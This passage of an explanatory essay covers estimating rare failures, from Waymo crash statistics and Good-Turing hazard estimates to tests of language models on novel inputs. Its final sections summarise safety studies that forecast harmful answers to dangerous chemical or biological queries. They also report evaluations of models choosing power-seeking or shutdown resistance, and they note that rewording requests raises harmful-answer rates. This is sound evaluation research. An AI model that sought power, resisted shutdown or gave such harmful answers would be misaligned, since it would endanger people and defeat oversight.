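Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to compare crash rates. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the others.

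### How much of the crash rate concerns perception

Most of Waymo's crashes are weak evidence of what its cars can detect. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The collision with the child in Santa Monica was the only one in which a moving Waymo drove into somebody and might plausibly share the blame. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, attributes 37 of 41 crashes involving a driving mistake mostly or entirely to other people. Both reviews rely on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes.

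These reviews are good news for Waymo, but they also mean that its overall crash rate would rise only slightly if its perception got worse. If cases like Santa Monica had been five times as common, the count would have risen from 78 to 82, an increase well within ordinary variation.

Crashes with pedestrians are more informative, because avoiding them depends heavily on detection. Waymo had 7 that caused injuries, compared with 93 expected. But a fleet could match that figure even if it failed to detect any pedestrian in an inflatable costume, as long as it met few of them.

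### Fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes of driverless cars to the end of 2024. Since then there have been three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026, by the count of the Texas lawyer Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*

- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** Several vehicles collided. Early reports did not blame the Waymo.
- **Tempe, 14 September 2025.** A motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was turning into a car park at 8 mph, and a second vehicle then hit the rider.
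- **Dallas, 7 August 2026.** An SUV hit a man who was crossing the road and threw him into the path of an oncoming Waymo. By Waymo's account, its car detected him, slowed and touched him at about 5 mph.

FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* cites the police in describing the same sequence of events in Dallas, and Axios cites a report that the police found nobody at fault. None of the three cases looks like a perception failure, though no final finding on the cause of the first two is public.

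Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, and a rough calculation supports this. The Institute's data contain 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, but it was in two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. The human rate may also be too high for Waymo's streets, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

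The US death rate includes deaths in crashes that involved a blameless driver, so leaving out the two crashes that Waymo apparently didn't cause would remove such cases from only one side of the comparison. Without those two crashes, the bound for deaths caused by Waymo would be 3 in 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million, which is about the US rate.

### Koopman's 20 years

The safety engineer Philip Koopman used the zero-failure bound to argue that Waymo could not yet claim to be saving lives. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, takes one fatal crash per 100 million miles as the human rate, so Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death. He was writing when it gave 50,000 paid rides a week, probably in mid-2024, and assumed 5 to 7 miles per ride. At 5 miles, that gives

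$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000 \times 5 \times 52} \approx 23 \text{ years} ,$$

and at 7 miles about 16.5, hence his round figure of 20.

Fleet growth has made the time estimate out of date, but the argument still holds. By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so 300 million miles would take about 75 weeks. But Koopman's condition of no deaths has not been met. After three fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 775 million miles to bring the upper bound on its fatal crash rate down to his human rate. At the current pace, it would reach that total around the end of 2028 if it were in no more fatal crashes, which is unlikely because other drivers keep hitting its cars.

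The other reply to Koopman is that injuries are common enough to measure now, and that a fleet with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes will presumably have fewer deaths too. This assumes that a similar share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo and for human drivers. Dividing the Institute's fatal rate by Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes gives a share of about one in ten for human drivers. For Waymo it may be two in three, because the two deaths happened in areas where the percentages imply serious crashes, and are probably among the three. Three crashes are far too few to establish that the shares differ. They plausibly could, however, because a car that avoids its own mistakes is left with the crashes that others cause, and some of those happen at very high speed.

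Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the initiating driver, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The crashes involved mistakes that humans make, so the result provides little evidence about errors unique to machines.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (January 2026) considered the question still open. It is open for deaths, but for injuries on city streets in the areas where Waymo has driven most, there is now strong evidence that its cars do better than the average driver.

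### What a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate counts only collisions, so the incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses don't affect the comparison. The cars could have passed every stopped bus they met without changing the figures, as long as no child stepped out in front of one. Entries into closed freeway lanes don't count either, and wouldn't have counted even with a collision, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

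A serious crash can fall outside the comparison between Waymo and human drivers, as one did in October 2025. Understanding AI reports that a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, sending the truck through a railing and more than 15 feet down onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Waymo doesn't count the crash because nothing touched its car. It counts only crashes with contact, since police data leave out vehicles that weren't hit. The rule is fair to both sides, but it captures human drivers' mistakes better than those of a car that typically errs by stopping in the wrong place.

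The remedy is to count dangerous events that don't end in a collision, along with the number of times a car met the same situation. If a fleet encountered 3,000 stopped school buses and passed 20, its failure rate would be 0.67 per cent, even if none of those passes caused a recorded crash. If it passed none, the zero-failure bound on that rate would be 1 in 1,000 buses. Miles are a poor substitute for encounters because most miles driven don't involve a school bus.

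### Estimating hazards nobody has logged

Counting encounters works only for hazards that somebody has named. Statisticians estimate the unseen mass, here the chance that the next hazard is of a new kind, from the number of kinds seen exactly once. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose a log contains $N$ hazards, and a hazard is of kind $k$ with probability $p_k$. The expected unseen mass is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^N$, the same expression as the error of Hutter's memorising learner. The probability that kind $k$ appears exactly once in the log is $Np_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}$. Adding these up gives the expected number of kinds seen once, $N_1$, and dividing by $N$ gives

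$$\frac{E[N_1]}{N} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1} ,$$

which is the expected unseen mass one observation earlier. For a long log the difference is negligible, so the estimate is simply $N_1/N$. It requires no knowledge of the frequencies or of how many kinds exist.

Here is a hypothetical log of 1,000 hazards.

| Times a kind appears in the log | Number of kinds | Number of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten | 12 | 800 |
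| Two to ten | 30 | 140 |
| Once | 60 | 60 |

The Good-Turing estimate is 60/1,000, so the next hazard has about a 6 per cent chance of being a new kind. The chance error is roughly $\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}/N$, where $N_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. If four kinds appear twice, the error is about 0.8 percentage points.

Estimating the risk from this requires knowing how often hazards occur and how often a new kind causes harm. If the fleet logs a hazard every 10,000 miles, it meets six new kinds per million miles. Nobody can observe how the car will handle kinds it hasn't met, but the log records its first encounter with each of the 102 kinds it has met. If none of those first encounters ended in a serious crash, the zero-failure bound is 3/102, or about 3 per cent. Multiplying by six gives an upper limit of about 0.18 serious crashes per million miles from new kinds alone.

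That is barely below the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo's crash record, with three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, gives an upper limit of 0.03 for all causes combined. Good-Turing is therefore a poor way to show that a fleet is safe, but it can show whether a list of hazards is nearly complete, which no crash rate can do.

The estimate also depends on how broad the categories of hazard are. If every hazard is its own category, the estimated unseen mass is 100 per cent, and with very broad categories it may be near zero. The estimate leaves out hazards that the car failed to notice, because they never enter the log.

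### Software updates

All these estimates assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo pools miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them by release would leave too little data and that most of its miles are recent. The second point is right. Comparing the June totals with Waymo's December 2025 figures shows that 35 per cent of the miles in its four older areas date from the first half of 2026. But even those miles may come from several releases.

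Suppose a company replaces its software every month and drives 4 million miles a week. Each release then covers about 17 million miles. If no one dies, the upper bound on the release's death rate is 17 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate in the Institute's data, so the company replaces each release before it has driven enough miles to show that its death rate is as low as the human rate. If a month passes without a serious injury, the upper bound on that rate is 0.17 per million miles, slightly below the human benchmark. Ordinary injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a large decline in safety within weeks.

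Older miles still provide some evidence if most updates change little. The bound also applies to updates. After 30 releases without a fatal new defect, the chance that the next one introduces such a defect is below 3/30, or 10 per cent, however many miles cars drove on each release. Koopman says his own figure of 20 years assumes that updates never create a defect, but the August 2025 release, after which cars passed school buses, shows that they do.

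A log of hazards stays useful longer than a log of failures. A software update does not change how common fallen trees are, so the estimate of new hazards remains valid. But the updated software may fail on hazards that the old version handled, and the failure log does not include them.

### New cities

A national total can also hide how little is known about a new area. The table applies the bound to each of Waymo's areas and lists the number of serious crashes that its percentages imply.

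| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Atlanta has had no serious crashes, but that record would not yet rule out a serious-crash rate above that of human drivers. Its data on airbag deployments and injuries are much stronger, because Waymo had already found statistically significant reductions there after 5.4 million miles. Cities with fewer miles, such as Dallas, aren't included in the comparison.

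Pooling the areas is reasonable if a car's skills carry over from one to another, and the similar results so far suggest that they largely do. But all five areas get almost no snow, so their combined 271 million miles provide little evidence about a winter in Minneapolis. New places also raise the unseen mass. If a tenth of the hazards come from a new city where 30 per cent are of new kinds, the 6 per cent in the example above rises to 8.4 per cent.

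### Clustered failures

The bound treats every mile as a separate trial, but cars with the same software can fail together. Waymo's 13 entries into construction zones in April and May 2026 came on three days, in groups of one, five and seven. If they had been independent, the chance error in the count would be $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 28 per cent. Treating each day as one event gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2 + 7^2}}{13} \approx 67\% ,$$

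so the 13 entries fix the rate less precisely than three independent failures would.

Clustering biases the Good-Turing estimate downwards. When seven cars enter the same closure on one evening, its layout counts as a kind seen seven times, although the fleet has encountered it only once. In the hypothetical log, suppose that 20 of the kinds seen two to ten times appeared five times each, with all five appearances at one site on one day. Counting each of these clusters as a single event leaves 920 events and 80 kinds seen once, which raises the estimated unseen mass from 6 to 8.7 per cent.

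The bound is weakest for a failure that affects the whole fleet. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, the service had announced more than 118 million driverless miles. Exposure to such a failure should be measured in time rather than miles, because a thousand cars running for one day provide only one day in which a shared fault could appear. A company that had operated for six years without a fleet-wide failure could conclude only that such failures happen less often than about once every two years, however many miles it had driven.

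## Tests of general-purpose models on rare and novel inputs

Queries to general-purpose models vary so much that most evidence about how these models handle unusual inputs comes from tests, where researchers decide how unusual each input is.

The distinction between rare, novel and hard inputs applies here too, although the task itself is often the novel part. A question about an obscure medieval bishop may be both rare and hard, so a wrong answer wouldn't show whether rarity or difficulty caused the error. The most useful tests vary one of the three properties and hold the other two as constant as possible.

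### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. They used two large sets of factual questions and mainly models whose training text is public. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they used software to count the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

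BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when its training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it contained about 10,000. Each tenfold increase added an average of roughly 10 percentage points. Hutter's memorising learner would have needed only one document. The count exaggerates BLOOM's weakness somewhat, because only a third of a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question. Even so, a fact with ten relevant documents would have about three usable ones, which is more than Hutter's learner needs.

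Questions about rare facts might be harder for anyone to answer. Kandpal and colleagues compared human answers and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is only a partial control, because the people had the background text in front of them while the models relied on memory. A more convincing experiment trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it again without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, so the documents themselves must have made much of the difference. Both versions of the model did badly on questions with few relevant documents.

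Larger models did better, but by extrapolation a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. Looking the fact up takes far fewer resources. When a search tool found a relevant document, accuracy depended less on how often the fact appeared in the training data. Many current models can search the web, so rare facts should now cause trouble mainly when a model answers from memory or the search fails.

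### Unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) looked for a similar effect in tasks that need no stored facts. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did much worse on unlikely messages than on likely ones, even though the same rule decodes both. The same pattern appeared in other tasks.

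| Task for GPT-4 | What changed | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Which variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Some of the errors were fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It had apparently recovered little more than the sentence's rough structure and filled in the rest with plausible English.

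In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 scored zero on most cipher shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. Reasoning in steps may help because shifting a single letter is a familiar operation even when the whole message is strange. Current models routinely reason this way, and many can write a short program that decodes any shift exactly. GPT-4's scores are therefore a poor guide to how often today's models would fail on ciphers, but they do show that rarity can cause errors even when the steps stay the same.

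### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, ran a comparable test with images. They edited pictures of 91 animals to add a leg, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

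The models answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. They averaged 17.05 per cent on the altered images and 2.12 per cent on those with extra legs. About three-quarters of their answers matched the usual version of the object. The optical illusions raised the average because they needed only a yes or no, and the models scored 51 per cent on them, about what guessing would give. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4 per cent.

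A simple calculation shows how prior knowledge can override a picture. Suppose a model combines what it knows about chickens with how well the image fits each possible answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{three legs} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{two legs} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{three legs})}{P(\text{two legs})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{three legs})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{two legs})} .$$

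If one chicken in a million has three legs, and the image fits three legs 1,000 times better than two, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of two. A clear photograph should favour three legs by far more than a million to one, so a model that still answers "two" is giving the image too little weight. This causes almost no errors on ordinary photographs, since a model that always answered "two" would be right about 999,999 chickens in a million.

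Several experiments support this account. A simple classifier that read the output of the models' image-processing stage counted the legs correctly 95 per cent of the time. This suggests the information was present before the language model produced its answer, although the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing. Removing the background, which makes an object less recognisable, raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.

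Vo and colleagues invented the grids for the test, so the models couldn't have learned their contents beforehand, but accuracy was still only 22 per cent. Many of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. A model can therefore form a strong expectation from the picture itself as well as from its training data.

Asking the models to check their answers barely helped. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 per cent on some questions, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so some images were hard for people too. GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released later in 2025, did similarly poorly and made the same kind of mistake.

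### Hazards outside the question

A model can also recognise a hazard and leave it out because the user asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air compressing the lung. Shin gave each model the same description with different instructions and measured

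$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{task}} ,$$

where $R$ is the share of cases in which the model reported the second finding, first when asked for all significant findings and then when given a narrow task. The calculation uses only cases that the model reported under the open instruction, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the gap.

When asked to report everything, the models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. None of the models mentioned it when told to report only the nodule, but that result mostly measures whether they follow instructions. The work-up request is more informative because it didn't forbid them from mentioning other findings.

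In a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding under a narrow instruction, though many of its responses were empty and only 9 pairs remained for the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 per cent, and its rate stayed at 96 per cent even with an instruction that any mention would count as a failure. Training can therefore largely prevent this kind of omission.

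The 64 descriptions pair each of eight nodules with each of eight dangerous findings, so they are weaker evidence than 64 unrelated cases. They also describe the hazard in words, so they don't test perception. In a second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star during this task, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image. This tendency to omit was weaker in a set of driving scenes, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

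None of this depends on the hazard being rare in the training data, but it matters for rare hazards because people tend to ask about the dangers they expect. Shin gave a second model an open-ended instruction to look for omissions. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases where Shin tried this, and raised 3 false alerts in 24 cases without a hazard.

### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence against a persistent weakness on unfamiliar inputs comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting and watching what changes. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

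To keep the games novel, the designers avoided similarities to existing video games and compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and use mostly different mechanics. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it, so the claim that humans can solve all the games means that some people can solve each one.

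The score rewards learning quickly. If people typically need $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than people. A model that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and failed all the others would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, so these models could rarely complete even the introductory levels efficiently.

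By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

### The standard and adapted setups

Scores depend heavily on what the model retains between moves. A reasoning model may write a long hidden chain of thought before each action. The standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, discards this reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning and condenses older parts of the conversation when the conversation grows too long.

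| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The July figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, but does not specify the setup.

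The adapted setup gives the model no hints about the games, but it raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the low reasoning setting from 17.5 to 98 per cent. This suggests that many failures on the standard setup came from the model losing track of rules it had already worked out. The adapted setup better indicates what a product that keeps its reasoning can do, while the standard setup allows a fairer comparison between developers.

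Agents built for the competition also rely on memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that stores confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The agent scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card.

Near-perfect scores on a test could partly reflect preparation for it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when solving older ARC puzzles, used the correct code numbers for colours although the prompt hadn't supplied them. The puzzles must have been well represented in its training data. That makes progress on ARC-AGI-2 harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

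Narrow preparation is a less likely explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3. Software that researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Training on huge numbers of home-made games might carry over better, and results on the private set can't rule that out. Frontier models are tested on a set of 55 games, so by the zero-failure bound even a perfect run is compatible with failing about 5 per cent (3/55) of games of the same kind.

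### Whether frequency still predicts errors

These tests differ in what they change and in how recent their models are.

| Test | What changes | What stays about the same | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Rarity of a fact in training text | Type of question | BLOOM and others from 2022 |
| McCoy and colleagues | Rarity of the answer, input or task variant | Steps required | GPT-4 |
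| Vo and colleagues | Whether the picture fits what is usual | Object and question | GPT-5 and Grok-4 |
| Shin | Scope of the instruction | Input and hazard | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | The task, which is new in every game | Basic concepts | GPT-6.2 Astra |

In the first three tests, models made many more errors on rarer or less expected inputs, and differences in difficulty don't fully explain the increase. General-purpose models up to 2025 therefore showed the pattern found in vision systems. The models that now solve ARC-AGI-3 are at least a generation newer than any in those three tests, so the old error rates shouldn't be applied to them.

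ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that the earlier weakness has gone, either. A picture of a three-legged chicken invites a familiar wrong answer, two legs, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 designers tried to make games unlike anything a model might know, so it has few habits to fall back on. A model that guesses a game's rule wrongly also sees the result and can try again, while a model that miscounts legs usually gets no sign of its mistake. The games combine basic ideas in new ways, which makes them more like a familiar object in an unusual position, such as a lorry on its side, than an object whose parts are unfamiliar.

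The best current models have thus nearly closed the gap on one important kind of novel task, where they can explore and remember what they learn. For facts recalled from memory, frequency probably still predicts errors, since a model can't work out a bishop's birthplace by reasoning. The most uncertain case is a familiar scene with one unexpected detail, which is also the case most like the reflective strips that stopped cars from braking for a pedestrian.

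Cheaper models remain far behind on novel tasks. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, at 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzle format dates from 2019, and at 2.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the difference is because ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test, but it also means that a small model's good score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar task.

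## Forecasts of rare language-model failures from small samples

A model that passes every test can still fail many times once it is in wide use. By the zero-failure bound, a model that passes 1,000 test queries could still fail on as many as 3 in every 1,000, or 3 million in a billion. People send language models billions of queries a day, so in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect behaviour that nobody saw during development to become prominent in use.

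Counting failures also discards information, because two queries that each got a safe answer in testing may carry very different risks. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, therefore measured the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then used the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger deployment would be.

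### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of the unwanted behaviour that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate $Q(100)$ and, roughly, $Q(1{,}000)$, but needs $Q(100{,}000)$ for a deployment of 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues first convert each query's probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p) ,$$

which rises with $p$ and can take any value, so an extrapolated score never gives a probability above 1. They then assume that among the riskiest queries, the share $S(\psi)$ scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

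$$\ln S(\psi) = b - a\psi , \qquad a > 0 .$$

For the one-in-$n$ query, $S = 1/n$, so $-\ln n = b - a\psi$ and

$$\psi = \frac{\ln n + b}{a} .$$

Since $-\ln p = e^{-\psi}$, this gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{-b/a}\, n^{-1/a} .$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query $10^{-4}$. The factor is then 2/3, and the last two rows of the table are forecasts.

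| Query | −ln *Q* | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The worst query accounts for only part of the risk. If a model answers 100,000 queries once each, adding up the probabilities along the same curve gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail, but this is still an assumption, and the forecast will be wrong if the tail bends beyond the last test query.

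The forecast also depends on very few queries, because Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. In the example, if the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.003 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would fall from 1.7 to about 0.3 per cent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

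| Forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. For the worst query, 72 per cent of the straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 per cent.

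An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. Most of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error was below 2 percentage points. Forecasting one chance in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion counts as a large error on this measure but makes little practical difference.

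The straight-line method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the straight-line method tends to overestimate. It treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but the riskiest query in a sample that size is typically rarer, at about one in 1,800. This error makes the line too steep. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but this bias is not a reliable safety margin because a bend in the tail can outweigh it.

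Measuring the probability of one fixed answer takes little compute, but a model can give the same harmful information in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting every answer that contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When the highest probability was below one half in the test set but above one half in the larger set, the method forecast the change 75 per cent of the time.

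The researchers also tested behaviour that can occur without a malicious user. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, like those a business might write for a customer-service assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts for the worst instructions had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude. Part of this accuracy comes from the higher probabilities in this test, since a forecast of 50 per cent can be too low by at most a factor of two. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do when free to act.

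### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A common safety test takes one answer per query. To find out how much this misses, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. None of the requests used a trick to bypass the models' safety training. The researchers first recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

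| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models tie on single answers but differ by 10 points after repeated sampling, so evaluators who test only one answer per query can also misjudge which of two models is safer.

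Another language model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and with this many answers even a very accurate judge can inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests. For at least some models, the judge must wrongly flag far fewer than one harmless answer in 10,000, since Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9 per cent. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. A person could check the requests with only one or two flagged answers, where a false alarm would matter most.

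Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, drawing answers from altered models that fail more often and reweighting the results. Their estimates matched those from the full samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers on average to produce one such failure.

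The full estimates are too noisy to check anything much rarer than that. Some of the reweighted estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low for a sample of 10,000 to confirm. As in driving simulation, a reweighted estimate will usually be too low if the altered model almost never fails in one of the ways the original does.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues then had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To confirm this, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording for 100 requests.

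| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it doesn't show that rewording raises the risk on average. But a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that the risk is low when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

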